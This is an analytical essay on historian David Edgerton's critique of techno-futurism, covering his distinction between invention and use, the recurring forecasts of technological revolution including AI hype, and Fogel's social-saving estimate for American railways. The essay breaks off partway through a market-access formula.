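# David Edgerton's critique of techno-futurism and of the claim that new inventions drive growth

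## Edgerton's starting point: invention is not the same as use

David Edgerton is a historian of technology and of twentieth-century Britain who teaches at King's College London. He is best known for arguing that people who write about technology usually equate it with new inventions, and so misjudge which machines and processes have mattered, when, and to whom. He aims this argument first at other historians, but also at techno-futurism, the habit of predicting that the newest technologies will transform society.

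Edgerton was born in Montevideo in 1959 and took a chemistry degree at Oxford and a doctorate in history at Imperial College London, according to *David Edgerton, PhD*, a profile by the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin. The research institute has hosted him while he works on a global history of production since 1900. He founded the Centre for the History of Science, Technology and Medicine at Imperial, directed it from 1993 to 2003, and moved with it to King's College London in 2013. His King's staff page, *David Edgerton*, gives equal prominence to his work on Britain, where he has argued that historians focused too much on welfare and national decline and missed the "warfare state".

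Edgerton's argument about technology began as ten "eclectic" theses in *De l'innovation aux usages* (1998), published in the French journal *Annales*. They were eclectic partly because he had collected them from scholarly traditions that had little contact with one another. An English version, *From innovation to use*, appeared in *History and Technology* in 1999, and a Spanish one, *De la innovación al uso*, in 2002. In an interview with OUP, his American publisher, Edgerton said he turned the paper into a book because of the reaction to it and a series of trips in the mid-1990s to India, Malaysia, Argentina and Uruguay, where very old machines were in plain view. India was still building British car models of the 1950s, and a few cars from the 1920s were still running in Uruguay. He came to think that Britain and the United States depended on old machines just as much, though less visibly.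 The book, *The Shock of the Old*, came out in 2006.

### Three words that run together

Edgerton defines invention as the creation of a new idea and innovation as the first use of one. His definition of innovation is much narrower than the everyday one, which can include almost anything new. Use covers what happens afterwards: how many people have the thing, where, for how long and for what purpose, and who mends it when it breaks. Household appliances show how much innovation and use can differ. Americans and Europeans began using vacuum cleaners and similar devices at about the same time, but Edgerton points out that many of these appliances were as common in American homes in the 1920s as they would be in British homes in the 1950s.

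Edgerton complains that most histories of technology are really histories of innovation. Popular timelines date flight to 1903, nuclear power to 1945, the contraceptive pill to 1955 and the internet to 1965, and leave out their later use. Academic books do something similar. Wiebe Bijker's well-known sociological study of three inventions, which Edgerton criticizes, follows the bicycle to 1890, the plastic Bakelite to 1920 and the fluorescent tube to 1945. Edgerton also noticed that English has special words for making new things and for their spread (invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion) but none for ordinary use or its decline.

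Edgerton acknowledges that none of this is new. He opens the theses by calling the point trivial, and he quotes the historian George Clark, who wrote in 1937 that adoption and use are what count in economic history. He complains that scholars agree with the point but don't change how they work.

Edgerton also argues that innovation-centred history, which dates and ranks technologies by when people invented or first used them, is a poor history of innovation. It follows the early lives of things that later became important and ignores nearly everything else that inventors were doing at the time. Books on the late nineteenth century dwell on organic chemistry, electricity and the first industrial laboratories. Edgerton writes in the book's chapter *Invention* that most inventors then worked in other fields, and that around 1900 individuals, not companies, still received the majority of patents.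 He wants both histories of innovation and histories of technology in use, and he told OUP that the point of the book was to stop people conflating them.

### What changes when use is counted

Use-centred history tracks which things people used, where, when and how much, regardless of how old the things were. Steam power is the standard example. It mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, both in absolute terms and relative to other sources of power, although histories place it in the industrial revolution, around 1800. In Britain, the first industrial country, its absolute importance kept growing after 1900. Britain also burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s, and the world burned more in 2000 than in 1950.

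Since the late 1960s, the world's factories have made many more bicycles than cars each year, even though the bicycle looks like a nineteenth-century machine that the car replaced. *The Shock of the Old* also includes a 1941 photograph of a farmer in Walla Walla County, Washington, driving twenty mules that are pulling a combine harvester through a wheat field. By then, tractors had been displacing draught animals in parts of the country for twenty-five years. The number of horses working on American farms had peaked only around 1915, well into the age of the car.

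These comparisons are not equally strong. The claim about steam covers its share of the work as well as the amount. The coal figures are totals, and world population more than doubled between 1950 and 2000, so coal tonnage could rise even as coal lost share to oil and gas. Comparing the numbers of bicycles and cars favors the bicycle, which is far cheaper. The figures do show that coal and the bicycle remained in use after the timelines stopped including them, which is enough for Edgerton's argument at this stage, but they cannot show that either was the leading technology of its time. Edgerton says that wide use does not prove importance, since a good substitute may have been available. Economic historians such as Robert Fogel, who studied American railways, built a method on this point.

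Studying use instead of invention changes the geography of the history of technology as well as its chronology. Invention has clustered in a few countries and, within them, in a few regions and firms, so in an innovation-centred account most places have no history of technology. Spain, Greece and Argentina become much more prominent in a history of use, as do women and the poor. One study that Edgerton cites found that women received only 1.4 per cent of American patents in ten sample years between 1905 and 1921, though they obviously used a great deal of technology in those years. His list of twentieth-century technologies therefore includes the sewing machine, corrugated iron, the rickshaw and the condom. He coined the term "creole technologies" for technologies that spread from their place of origin and find greater use elsewhere.

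### Late peaks, old machines and failed inventions

The first consequence is that a technology typically reaches its greatest use decades after its invention. When Edgerton wrote, use of both electricity and cars was still growing more than a century after their introduction. Economic effects lag too. Economists measure them through productivity, or output per unit of input, usually per hour worked. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, Edgerton dates electricity's largest effect on the productivity of American industry to the 1920s, not the 1880s. Some economists class electricity, steam and computing as general-purpose technologies, which are said to raise productivity across the whole economy. They have used the same delay to explain why computers were slow to raise measured productivity. Edgerton accepts that the effects had been dated too early, but he thinks correcting the dates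 still leaves open which technologies had the effects and how large they were.

Old and new things also work side by side, often in the same machine. In March 2004 newspapers around the world reported the flight of NASA's X-43A, an unmanned aircraft that flew at about seven times the speed of sound for ten seconds. One newspaper presented it as the culmination of a century of steady progress. Edgerton pointed out that a B-52 bomber built in the 1950s had carried the craft into the air. Its engine was a supersonic version of the ramjet, which had powered a British anti-aircraft missile designed in the same decade. And in the 1960s pilots had flown a rocket plane, the X-15, at 6.7 times the speed of sound. A working engine of the new type was a real step, but the flight was a small addition to a large stock of old equipment.

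Armies still used horses and mules on a large scale in the Second World War. In *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, his review of the book for *The New Yorker*, Steven Shapin cites the more than ten thousand that a single American division used in the Italian campaign. Hitler's army took more horses into Russia than Napoleon's had.

Sometimes an old technique comes back after people have given it up. Moldova lost 60 per cent of its output after the Soviet Union broke up, and by 2001 this collapse had driven people back to spinning wheels, looms and wooden grape presses. Shipbreaking is a stronger example, because the industry became less mechanised worldwide while the world economy was growing. In the 1980s Taiwan led the industry, using specialised docks. By 1995 India, Pakistan and Bangladesh had more than 80 per cent of the market, and thousands of barefoot workers there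 took ships apart on open beaches with hardly any equipment. The work moved because those countries wanted scrap steel.

The third consequence, and the most relevant to how people talk about new technology, is that most inventions fail. Edgerton notes that only a small proportion of patents go into use, and that owners have kept 10 per cent or fewer in force for the full permitted time. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an owner may also let a patent lapse once a successful product is out of date. He argues that failure on this scale is unavoidable because inventors produce far more than any society could adopt. They often come up with several answers to the same need, so choosing one means rejecting the others.

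It follows that "resistance to new technology" is a poor description of what people do when they decline an invention. Edgerton considers such refusals normal in an inventive age ("Resistance is required"), whereas commentators tend to treat them as a kind of backwardness for psychologists to explain. At the start of the twentieth century, for example, petrol cars were briefly less common in the United States than either steam or electric ones, and electric vehicles made up about a fifth of Berlin's motor taxis between 1907 and 1918. Petrol cars then became dominant nearly everywhere, partly because batteries were troublesome to maintain and electricity networks did not reach far enough. Such a rejection need not be permanent. The electric car was a failed invention for most of a century, but it was already making a comeback when Edgerton wrote.

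Edgerton still supports invention. When Oxford University Press asked him which technology he wished nobody had invented, he was tempted to say none, and added, "The more invention the better." He wants research policy to encourage both more ideas and a greater willingness to stop projects at the right time.

Edgerton says less about how a society picks the few inventions it keeps. A review in American Scientist (2007) called the book pathbreaking but objected that it ignored patents, and with them the incentives and markets that influence which discoveries spread. The chapter on invention does discuss patents at some length, but as a bad measure of inventiveness and hardly at all as a reward that might encourage invention, so the larger objection stands. Edgerton does doubt that markets choose well, though he doesn't develop that doubt into an account of how inventions are selected. He suggests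 that many small decisions can add up to a poor result, and mentions the argument that public transport would have served the world better than mass car ownership.

### The trouble with the word "technology"

As early as 2006, Edgerton thought his questions would be easier to answer if people thought about "things" instead of "technology". People speak of "our" technology, meaning that of a whole age or society, and then treat it as an independent force in history. Talk of "our technology" hides the fact that things have owners, and that most people live in houses and work with tools that belong to someone else.

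Edgerton still used the word "technology" in the book, including in its subtitle. In October 2024 he told Alexander Schatten, on the podcast *Zukunft Denken*, that he would not use the term if he were writing the book again, because it combines several different concepts. The French and Spanish versions of his theses partly avoided this problem by using *techniques* and *técnicas* in their titles, words for particular ways of doing things. In a June 2026 interview with Philip Bell in *Generative Futures*, he described the discussion of technology as a strange area in which "we don't really know what it is", and pointed out that the word properly means the study of the technical arts.

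The confusion Edgerton describes matters in practice. The claim that technology drives history might mean that the tools people have shape how they live, which is plausible and would hold even in a society where nobody invented anything. Or it might mean that each new invention changes society, which is a much stronger claim, and a doubtful one if most inventions are never used. Because the word "technology" covers both tools in use and new inventions, people can easily mistake evidence for the first claim for evidence for the second.

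Edgerton writes on the first page of *The Shock of the Old* that the world "is indeed changing radically", and he has repeatedly denied saying that little changes, as readers sometimes assume he does. He told strategy+business, in *Technology and Its Discontents*, that he wanted to celebrate rapid change. He opposed "pseudo-change" and the cult of future change, which he thought often served as a reason for doing nothing in the present. His example was global warming, where people called for technical solutions ten or twenty years away instead of measures they could already take. He also recognises how fast computing has advanced. The number of components on a chip had grown about a hundredfold every decade for forty-five years, a rate he calls unprecedented. But he says nothing else, then or earlier, had improved nearly as fast, so the chip cannot represent technical change in general.

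## The argument that predictions of technological revolution repeat themselves

Edgerton criticises techno-futurism partly for repeating old predictions. *The Shock of the Old* lists many inventions that people expected to end war, for reasons that hardly varied. They thought railways, steamships, radio, the aeroplane and later the internet would bring distant peoples together, and that ironclad battleships, Alfred Nobel's explosives, the bomber and the atomic bomb would make war too destructive to fight. Other promises also recurred. Racial minorities would find new careers, first driving cars, then flying aeroplanes and finally working with computers. The vacuum cleaner, and later the washing machine, would liberate women.

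Two world wars proved most of the peace forecasts wrong. The forecast for the atomic bomb is harder to judge, because the major powers have not fought a general war since its invention and many strategists give the bomb some of the credit.

The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" has a similar history. The World Economic Forum popularised it in the mid-2010s, with AI as the main novelty, but the American historical sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes was already using it in 1948. He counted a first revolution based on iron, steam and textiles, a second based on chemistry and steel, and a third, still under way, based on electrification and automatic machinery. He expected atomic energy and supersonic flight to bring an "even more staggering" fourth soon. In the 1960s he decided instead that the fourth had begun in 1935 and that a fifth was under way. Edgerton told this story to a House of Lords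 committee in 2017, and the official transcript is UK Parliament's *Professor David Edgerton, Professor Peter McOwan and Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2017).

Barnes was not the first to use the phrase, which Slate's *The World Economic Forum Is Wrong* (2016) traces to a 1940 document by Albert Carr, "America's Last Chance". Simos, Konstantis and colleagues argue in *An Intellectual History of AI* that people have discussed AI as part of more than one promised transformation, first a coming "information society" and only later a fourth industrial revolution. Barnes's redating is more damaging than the repetition, because he can't have had a clear idea of what would count as a revolution if he could move one from the near future to thirteen years in the past.

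Edgerton's third example is the flight of NASA's X-43A in March 2004, which led to predictions that passengers would soon travel from London to Australia almost instantly. "Yet again", Edgerton added. The trip still takes most of a day. The X-43A was only slightly faster than the X-15 rocket plane of the 1960s. NASA (2004) gives its speed as 6.83 times the speed of sound, against 6.7 for the X-15. But on 16 November 2004 another X-43A flew at more than 9.6 times the speed of sound, according to NASA, with an engine that took its oxygen from the air, as the X-15's rocket did not. The example is therefore evidence against the newspapers, which had forgotten the X-15, more than against the engineers.

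### Why the forecasts keep coming

Edgerton thinks that each forecast is convincing only if people forget the previous one. The bomber was supposed to end war, and in the middle of 1945 the atomic bomb took over that role. Anyone who remembered the earlier prediction would have been slow to believe the new one. People also forget older methods. They celebrate online shopping without mentioning the mail-order catalogue, and discuss genetic engineering without mentioning plant and animal breeding.

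The people who promote new technologies also have reasons to keep making such forecasts. Edgerton told Bell that such talk is public relations aimed at investors in particular, and at governments whose support new technologies need. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) gives an example from Yarden Katz's work on the early 2010s, when large American technology firms promoted an "AI Revolution" that helped them sell data science and machine learning services. Edgerton put less blame on journalists. He told the Lords that there was "a problem of elite understanding", and that people who believe a particular technique drives social change start treating experts in it as authorities on society.

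Edgerton also thinks that old publicity has come to be accepted as history. The standard lists of important twentieth-century technologies closely resemble claims that promoters made before anyone could have studied the effects. The lists mostly agree about which technologies mattered but disagree about when, and Edgerton takes this as a sign that nobody did a detailed analysis. He may be right, but the evidence is indirect. If people at the time had noticed electricity because it really was important, historians would have ended up with much the same list.

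Promised revolutions can also become excuses for inaction, as Edgerton argued about global warming. Edward Tenner, a historian of technology who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 2007, found a clearer case. In the 1950s Lord Cherwell, an adviser to Winston Churchill, successfully advised against modernising Britain's railways, partly because he expected helicopters to make rail less important. Tenner also suggested that optimism about nuclear power may have distracted people from the dangers of fossil fuels. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann thought energy might soon be free. He knew burning fossil fuels would probably warm the planet, but he expected people to learn to control the climate. The railway example is stronger because the forecast contributed to a decision.

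### Harold Wilson's speech and the case of AI

On 19 December 2017 Edgerton gave evidence to the House of Lords select committee on AI, at a session about how the public discusses AI. The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, asked how people could get beyond utopian and dystopian stories. Edgerton suggested looking back to see how unoriginal the arguments were. When the chairman called this "quite an intellectual approach", Edgerton demonstrated it by reading out a passage "from some time ago".

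Edgerton described a set of claims about automation before revealing that Harold Wilson had made them in 1963. Wilson said that automation was replacing the human functions of memory and judgement, and that computers already had far more of both than any person or group of people. He said that change was coming faster to white-collar work than to engineering, because a wage sheet was easier to program than an engineering job. He also said that a line of machine tools could now produce new machine tools without human help, and that machines would control people unless people asserted control over them.

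Wilson was then leading the Labour party in opposition. Ledgerwood (2023) recounts in *Harold Wilson* that Wilson gave the speech to his party's conference in Scarborough on 1 October 1963 to present a plan for modernising British industry through science, and that Labour won the election a year later. The self-copying machine tools he described were an old idea. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace the idea of self-reproducing, evolving machines back about 150 years, and complain that people debating AI rarely look further back than the 1940s.

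The chairman asked whether the answer was to keep telling people that "we have been here before". Edgerton said yes, and added that without evidence to the contrary, one should assume that most of this rhetoric was "just reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago". Computer Weekly's *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee* quoted this as "just reheated rhetoric from years ago" and left out both the word "most" and the exception for contrary evidence, which made a cautious rule sound like a flat dismissal. Another witness, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, recalled AI hype from thirty years earlier, when people claimed that computer programs called expert systems would discover mines. He said it had been "utter puff".

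Edgerton was harsher in June 2026, when Bell read him some comparisons between AI and earlier technologies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI more profound than electricity or fire. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI, had likened it to the printing press, and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Edgerton called such comparisons "a PR gambit". He thought the speakers only meant that AI would be big, and could just as well have chosen the wheel as fire. People had already compared the Human Genome Project with the Manhattan Project.

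Edgerton also called AI "very largely hype" and said that it had not yet had a major impact, so he proposed comparing it with other cases of hype, such as the claim that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". His criticism of the promoters is convincing, since calling AI "more profound than fire" explains almost nothing about it. But his own comparison has a similar weakness, because nuclear power is a good parallel for AI only if AI also disappoints, which is the point in dispute. Later in the interview he said that no new technique has an exact parallel in the past, which limits what we can learn about AI from the nuclear case.

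### What follows from repetition

If people have said the same thing about many earlier inventions, one might conclude that the rhetoric is unoriginal, that it is weak evidence, or that the latest prediction is false. Edgerton's examples are enough to show that the rhetoric is unoriginal. They also make it weak evidence, for a reason that probability theory makes precise. Hearing a forecast should raise someone's confidence in it only if people are more likely to make such forecasts when they are true. Bayes's rule puts this in terms of odds:

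odds after hearing the forecast = odds before × (chance of hearing it if a revolution is coming ÷ chance of hearing it if none is coming)

If promoters announce a revolution almost every time, the announcement is about equally likely whether or not a new machine will transform society. Someone who gave the machine a one-in-twenty chance of doing so before the launch event should therefore give it about the same chance afterwards.

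Repetition alone can't show that a prediction is false. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is a poor guide to fires, but it doesn't show that the house is safe. Similarly, if people predict a technological revolution whether or not one is coming, their predictions leave the odds of one unchanged.

Past failures could still justify giving the next promised revolution low odds at the outset. If nineteen of the last twenty had failed to happen, one in twenty would be a reasonable starting estimate for the next. That estimate requires a count of successes as well as failures, and Edgerton mostly gives failures. He criticizes historians for following only the inventions that succeeded, but a list made up mainly of failed forecasts is selective in the opposite direction. A proper count would also require a fixed definition of "revolution".

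People also use past failures to dismiss worries about technology. At another of the committee's hearings, on 14 November 2017, Viscount Ridley pointed out that people had been issuing terrible warnings about automation and jobs ever since the threshing machine. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories adopted computers. Ridley said employment had grown instead, and asked why this time should be different. Richard Susskind, who has written about the future of the professions, answered that machines would eventually be able to do the new jobs too. His prediction may be wrong, but his argument was about what the machines could do.

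*Dream machine* (2026) describes another version of the argument, common in technology companies' presentations, that because people resisted every earlier disruptive technology, anyone who resists this one must be wrong. Since this kind of argument can be used to dismiss hopes, fears and objections equally well, it can't show which of them are justified. Scepticism also repeats itself. According to *Technology Ethics in Action*, an AI engineer at MIT complained in 1976 that his colleagues named their programs for what they hoped for rather than what the programs did.

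Edgerton's rule is easier to defend in his own wording, that a busy committee should give grand rhetoric little weight until someone produces evidence. This is sensible as long as people then look for the evidence. They have to examine the machines themselves, because they can't learn from history what a new machine can do.

The sociologist Lord Giddens, who admired *The Shock of the Old*, offered some evidence at the same hearing as Edgerton. He said that only a few years earlier, people had thought self-driving cars were completely impossible. By 2026 Waymo was running a paid driverless taxi service in several American cities. When another peer later raised automated cars, Edgerton replied that he could see many arguments for not having them, and for having buses, trains, walking and cycling. Those may be good reasons to reject the cars, but they do not bear on whether the cars work.

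### Forecasts that came true late

Some repeated forecasts have come at least partly true, including the hope that communications would make the world smaller. Edgerton himself notes that the real cost of telephone calls fell by about 99 per cent over the twentieth century, although this did not bring peace.

H. G. Wells, whom Edgerton counts among the sources of clichés about technology, was sometimes too cautious in his forecasts. In a preface to his novel *The World Set Free*, he admitted that war aeroplanes had arrived about twenty years earlier than he had forecast, and suggested that atomic energy might not be released until 1956, or even 2056. The first atomic bombs fell in 1945. In the novel, a war fought with such bombs leads to a world government, which has never been formed. Wells predicted the weapon better than he predicted how people would respond to it. The telephone forecasts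 went wrong in the same way, though a few cases do not establish a general rule.

In his 2007 review, Tenner illustrated misplaced hype with a prediction by the AI researcher Rodney Brooks that within fifty years a computer would be able to recognise whether something was a hat, a chair or a shoe. Brooks had failed to solve this problem in his 1981 doctoral thesis, but within about a decade of the review, image-recognition software could do it well. Tenner also mentioned a reported South Korean plan to put a robot in every household by 2013, which came to nothing. A reader in 2007 who knew only that both forecasts sounded like old hype could not have told which would succeed.

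In his 1963 speech, Wilson claimed that computers' judgement was already far beyond any human being's. He was wrong, but by 2026 AI systems could exercise judgement of a limited kind. They could write a program, test it, work out why it failed and decide what to try next.

Wilson's claim that machines could reproduce without help is still false. By 2026 AI systems were helping programmers write the software for new AI systems, but people still directed the work and ran the factories that made the chips. Wilson's errors about the computers of 1963 did not show what later machines would be able to do. The abilities of AI systems in 2026 also do not show that AI will transform society, because that depends on how people use it and on its economic effects.

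The novelist Bruce Sterling, reviewing the book in Strange Horizons, defended forecasters even when they are wrong. He agreed that futurism keeps repeating itself, including in its forecasts of world peace, but said it does so because it expresses lasting human aspirations, which are "old, but not passé". This explains why people keep making the forecasts, but doesn't give a reason to believe them.

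Tenner defended hype on more practical grounds. Most inventions fail, so inventors and investors need encouragement, and hype can be an "adaptive strategy" that provides it. He wrote that a project everybody overlooks cannot succeed, though a well-funded one may still fail. If he is right, a forecast can help bring about what it predicts by attracting money and talented people. But hype can attract money to bad projects as easily as to good ones, and Tenner accepted that talk of revolution sometimes holds innovation back. Edgerton told the Lords that hyping one technique over another "is not a cost-free exercise". He thought Britain would have been better off without its advanced gas-cooled nuclear reactors or the supersonic airliner Concorde.

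## Measuring an invention against its best alternative

Edgerton's view that Britain would have been better off without Concorde is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been absent. In *The Shock of the Old* he argues that most judgements of a technology's importance depend on a counterfactual, though people rarely state it. He agrees with the many people who find this kind of history unsatisfactory ("And so it is"), but he sees no way to avoid it.

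People who call an invention important often assume, without saying so, that there was nothing else to use. Edgerton cites a newspaper article that described a world without computers as barely able to work, and concluded that computers were extraordinarily significant. He thought the article had described what would happen if every computer suddenly stopped. People who had never had electronic computers would have carried on with punched-card machines, slide rules and teams of clerks using calculating machines. Alternatives are easy to overlook even when they already exist. In the mid-1980s Edgerton asked some engineering students what could replace satellites for long-distance communication. They could think of nothing, although companies were then laying fibre-optic cables around the world.

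Edgerton uses the paper clip to challenge the milder assumption that alternatives existed but were much worse. Offices everywhere use paper clips, but nobody thinks they changed the world, because people could staple their papers, pin them or put them in a folder. The clip is slightly better for many purposes, and a slight advantage is enough to make a thing common. Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* (2013) argues more generally that an innovation that displaces another product probably had a cost advantage, but that its success doesn't show how large the advantage was.

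### Fogel's railways

The American economic historian Robert Fogel tried to measure such an advantage in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Most historians then thought that railways had been indispensable to American growth. Fogel asked how much more it would have cost in 1890 to ship the same goods between the same places without them. He called the answer the social saving:

social saving = (unit cost by the best alternative − unit cost by rail) × traffic carried by rail

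Dividing the social saving by national output gives it as a share of the economy. Suppose a country with an output of $1 billion sends 50 million tons of freight by rail at $2 a ton, and canals and wagons would have cost $3 a ton. The social saving is $1 a ton on 50 million tons, or $50 million, which is 5 per cent of output. It would be 5 per cent even if the railways carried nearly all the country's freight.

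The result depends heavily on the alternative. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025) reuses Fogel's freight rates, which were 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon. Boats were cheaper than trains at these rates, but Fogel also counted the costs of slower journeys, lost cargo and canals that froze in winter. Railways saved most where they replaced wagons. *Social Savings* (Leunig, 2010), a survey of the method, notes that Fogel's saving would have exceeded a third of national income if wagons had been the only alternative. Fogel thought Americans would have built more canals without railways, and he planned 37 of them, about 5,000 miles in all, checking the gradients along each route.

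He estimated that railways saved 0.6 per cent of national output on long-distance farm shipments. For all freight, he put the saving at no more than 4.7 per cent, partly by a crude extrapolation from farm goods. Edgerton rounds this to "less than 5 per cent" and says that without railways the United States would have had to wait until 1891 or 1892 for the output it reached in 1890. He doesn't give a growth rate, but 4 per cent a year produces about the same answer. If output without railways would have been 95 per cent of its actual level, then

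years of delay = ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln(1.04) ≈ 1.3

In a review essay on Fogel's book, the economic historian Lance Davis gives a much shorter delay, with Americans reaching the income per head of 1 January 1890 by 31 March. He doesn't show his working, but if income per head was growing at 2 per cent a year, a three-month delay implies a saving of about 0.5 per cent. That is close to Fogel's figure for long-distance farm shipments alone, so Edgerton's longer delay better summarises the whole book.

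Fogel's 4.7 per cent leaves out passengers. *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology* (Crafts, 2004) lists a separate estimate of 2.6 per cent for American passenger travel in 1890. The two estimates treat demand differently, so their sum is rough, but a total of 7.3 per cent would mean a delay of about 1.9 years, which still fits Edgerton's dates.

Fogel also deliberately made his figure too high by assuming that people would have shipped as much at the higher price, when in practice they would have shipped less. According to Leunig, Fogel later calculated that his farm estimate would fall by 28 per cent if each 1 per cent rise in price cut traffic by about 1 per cent.

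Estimates for other countries vary widely. Crafts lists freight savings of 4.1 per cent of output for England and Wales in 1865, 26 per cent for Argentina in 1913 and 31.5 per cent for Mexico in 1910. Leunig warns against close comparisons, since the researchers made different assumptions, but he suggests that an obvious reason for the gap is that countries that industrialised later had built few canals. This supports Edgerton's argument that an invention's importance depends on the alternatives. The 5 per cent figure applies to a country with good waterways, so it can't be a general estimate of what railways were worth.

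### The bomb, the V-2, reactors and the Pill

Edgerton points out that nobody had assessed twentieth-century cars, electricity or civil aviation in as much detail as Fogel assessed railways. His own comparisons are rougher. The best known concerns the atomic bomb, which cost just under $2 billion to develop and make. The United States spent about $3 billion on some 4,000 B-29 bombers. After the war, an official American survey estimated that 220 B-29s carrying ordinary bombs could have done the same damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and 125 the same as the Nagasaki bomb. At the average price, those 345 aircraft cost about $260 million, and they could be used again. That figure leaves out fuel, crews, bombs and airfields.

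American planners had asked the air force to reserve some cities for the atomic bomb, because ordinary raids might have destroyed them first. Edgerton adds that the money spent on the bomb could have bought a third more tanks or five times as many heavy guns. He suggests that the project may therefore have lengthened the war.

Edgerton's figures are good evidence that the bomb was an expensive way to destroy two cities. They are weaker evidence that extra tanks and guns would have shortened the war, since that would be true only if the Allies were short of them. The comparison also leaves out one of the original reasons for the project, the fear that Germany would build a bomb first. If Germany had done so, more B-29s would not have been a substitute for an American bomb.

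Edgerton also denies that the bombs ended the war. He thinks Japan was already close to surrender, and that the Soviet declaration of war and a change in the terms on offer were decisive. Some historians also emphasise the Soviet attack, while others think the bombs were decisive. Their effects are hard to separate because the bombings and the Soviet attack came within a few days of each other in August 1945. If the bombs did bring the surrender forward, comparing their damage with that of ordinary raids leaves out their most important effect.

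The German V-2 rocket is an easier case. Germany spent about $500 million on it and built nearly 6,000, each able to deliver about a ton of explosive once. An aeroplane could carry several times as much and make repeated trips. At least 10,000 slave labourers died making the rockets, about twice as many people as the rockets killed. Edgerton says that all the V-2s together had less destructive power than one large air raid. By weight this seems wrong, since 6,000 rockets would have carried about 6,000 tons of explosive, and the survey estimated that 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs would have matched the damage at Hiroshima. He may still be right about the damage, because V-2s were too inaccurate to concentrate on a target.

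Edgerton also cites an estimate that Germany could have built 24,000 fighter aircraft instead of the rocket. It might not have been able to fly them, since he reports that Allied attacks on synthetic oil plants had crippled its fuel supply. But the rocket achieved so little for the resources it used that even far fewer fighters would probably have been more useful.

Britain chose advanced gas-cooled reactors in 1965. Edgerton cites a forecast that they would cost the country about £2 billion more, in 1975 prices, than a programme of pressurised water reactors. The comparison is fair because both types produce electricity, and counting the benefit of lower carbon emissions than coal would hardly change it because both have that benefit. The forecast is evidence that Britain chose the wrong reactor, but it doesn't show that nuclear power was a mistake. Edgerton also makes the broader claim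 that atomic power and rockets are as likely to have made the world poorer as richer, but he offers no calculation for it.

Edgerton has figures for the use of alternatives to the contraceptive pill, but none for what the pill itself changed. Annual condom sales in Britain rose from about 43 million in 1949 to 150 million in the late 1960s, and women could also use diaphragms and caps. He therefore thinks it implausible that only the pill could have made the sexual revolution possible.

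That is a modest claim, and probably true. But Edgerton also says that the Pill was more effective than earlier contraceptives, and that people could take it well before sex and discuss it in public. Those advantages may have made the revolution faster or larger, and we can't tell whether they did by counting condoms. The later revival of the condom doesn't help much in answering that question either, because people turned to it in the 1980s largely to protect themselves from AIDS.

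### Spin-offs, improvement and uses with no substitute

Defenders of an expensive project often say that a direct comparison misses its spin-offs, the secondary benefits credited to a technology outside its main purpose. Edgerton replies that nobody has properly assessed these benefits and that the argument was mostly propaganda. His example is Teflon, which the chemical company DuPont invented in 1938, though people often credit it to the American space programme. By 1961 a French company was selling a million Teflon-coated frying pans a month in the United States. He also treats Britain's early nuclear power programme as a spin-off from making plutonium for bombs, and argues that a spin-off can lose money.

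Fogel had tested a similar claim, that railways' orders for rails and engines had built up American industry. Davis reports that in the decades before the Civil War railways accounted for about 17 per cent of the change in iron output and less than 3 per cent of the change in manufacturing as a whole. This is better evidence than the story of Teflon, which disproves only one claim. NASA also takes credit for improvements in pacemakers and smoke detectors, among other things. To find out what these spin-offs were worth, someone would have to estimate whether other researchers would have made the same improvements anyway, and what else the money could have produced.

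A comparison made at one date can also underrate a technology that is still improving. Economists distinguish static efficiency, which concerns what works best now, from dynamic efficiency, which concerns what may work better over time. Edgerton concedes the point for nuclear weapons. The hydrogen bomb was so much more destructive than the bombs of 1945 that, combined with the rocket, it made "a certain sort of sense" in terms of destruction per dollar. Someone judging the atomic bomb and the rocket by their wartime records would have missed this.

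Steam engines are a civilian example. Leunig cites an estimate by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that in 1800 they were worth only about 0.2 per cent of British output, and adds that the figure must have grown later. But the alternatives might have improved too. Davis notes that Fogel held the price of water transport constant, even though canal companies with more traffic might have found ways to reduce it.

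An invention is harder to measure when it had no alternative, because the social-saving formula then has no price to use for comparison. Edgerton accepts that this is true of some uses of electricity. He says electronics has hardly any substitute, and many uses of computers may have none.

Crafts explains that the usual calculation treats an invention as a cheaper version of something people already had, so it can miss new qualities such as speed. Rail passengers could travel faster than anyone had before. Leunig (2006) estimated in *Time is money* that by 1912 the social saving from passenger railways in England and Wales was 14 per cent of national income, mostly from time saved. The figure falls to 6 per cent once it allows for trips that people would not have made at the old cost. Even the lower figure is higher than Fogel's for all American freight.

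### Later tests of the 5 per cent figure

Other economic historians soon challenged Fogel's figure. Crafts reports that Albert Fishlow, who published his own study of American railways in 1965, continued to argue that the freight saving in 1890 was at least 10 per cent of output.

In 1969 Paul David, whose work on electricity Edgerton uses elsewhere, objected that Fogel had counted only the savings on transport. Cheap freight lets a factory sell to a larger market, and if its costs per item fall as it grows, its customers gain too. David suggested that the full benefit could be ten times the social saving. Leunig calls this a very strong claim and notes that David named no industry where it had happened. Leunig himself offers the retailer Sears as a plausible case. Its 1897 mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages, and the company needed fast, reliable delivery to sell on that scale.

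Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck tried a different approach in 2016. By 1890 railways reached almost everywhere, and a new line could change trade in counties far away, so comparing places with and without a railway would have been misleading. They mapped the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used it to calculate each county's "market access". In simplified form, this is

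market access of a county = sum over all other counties of (population × shipping cost^−θ)

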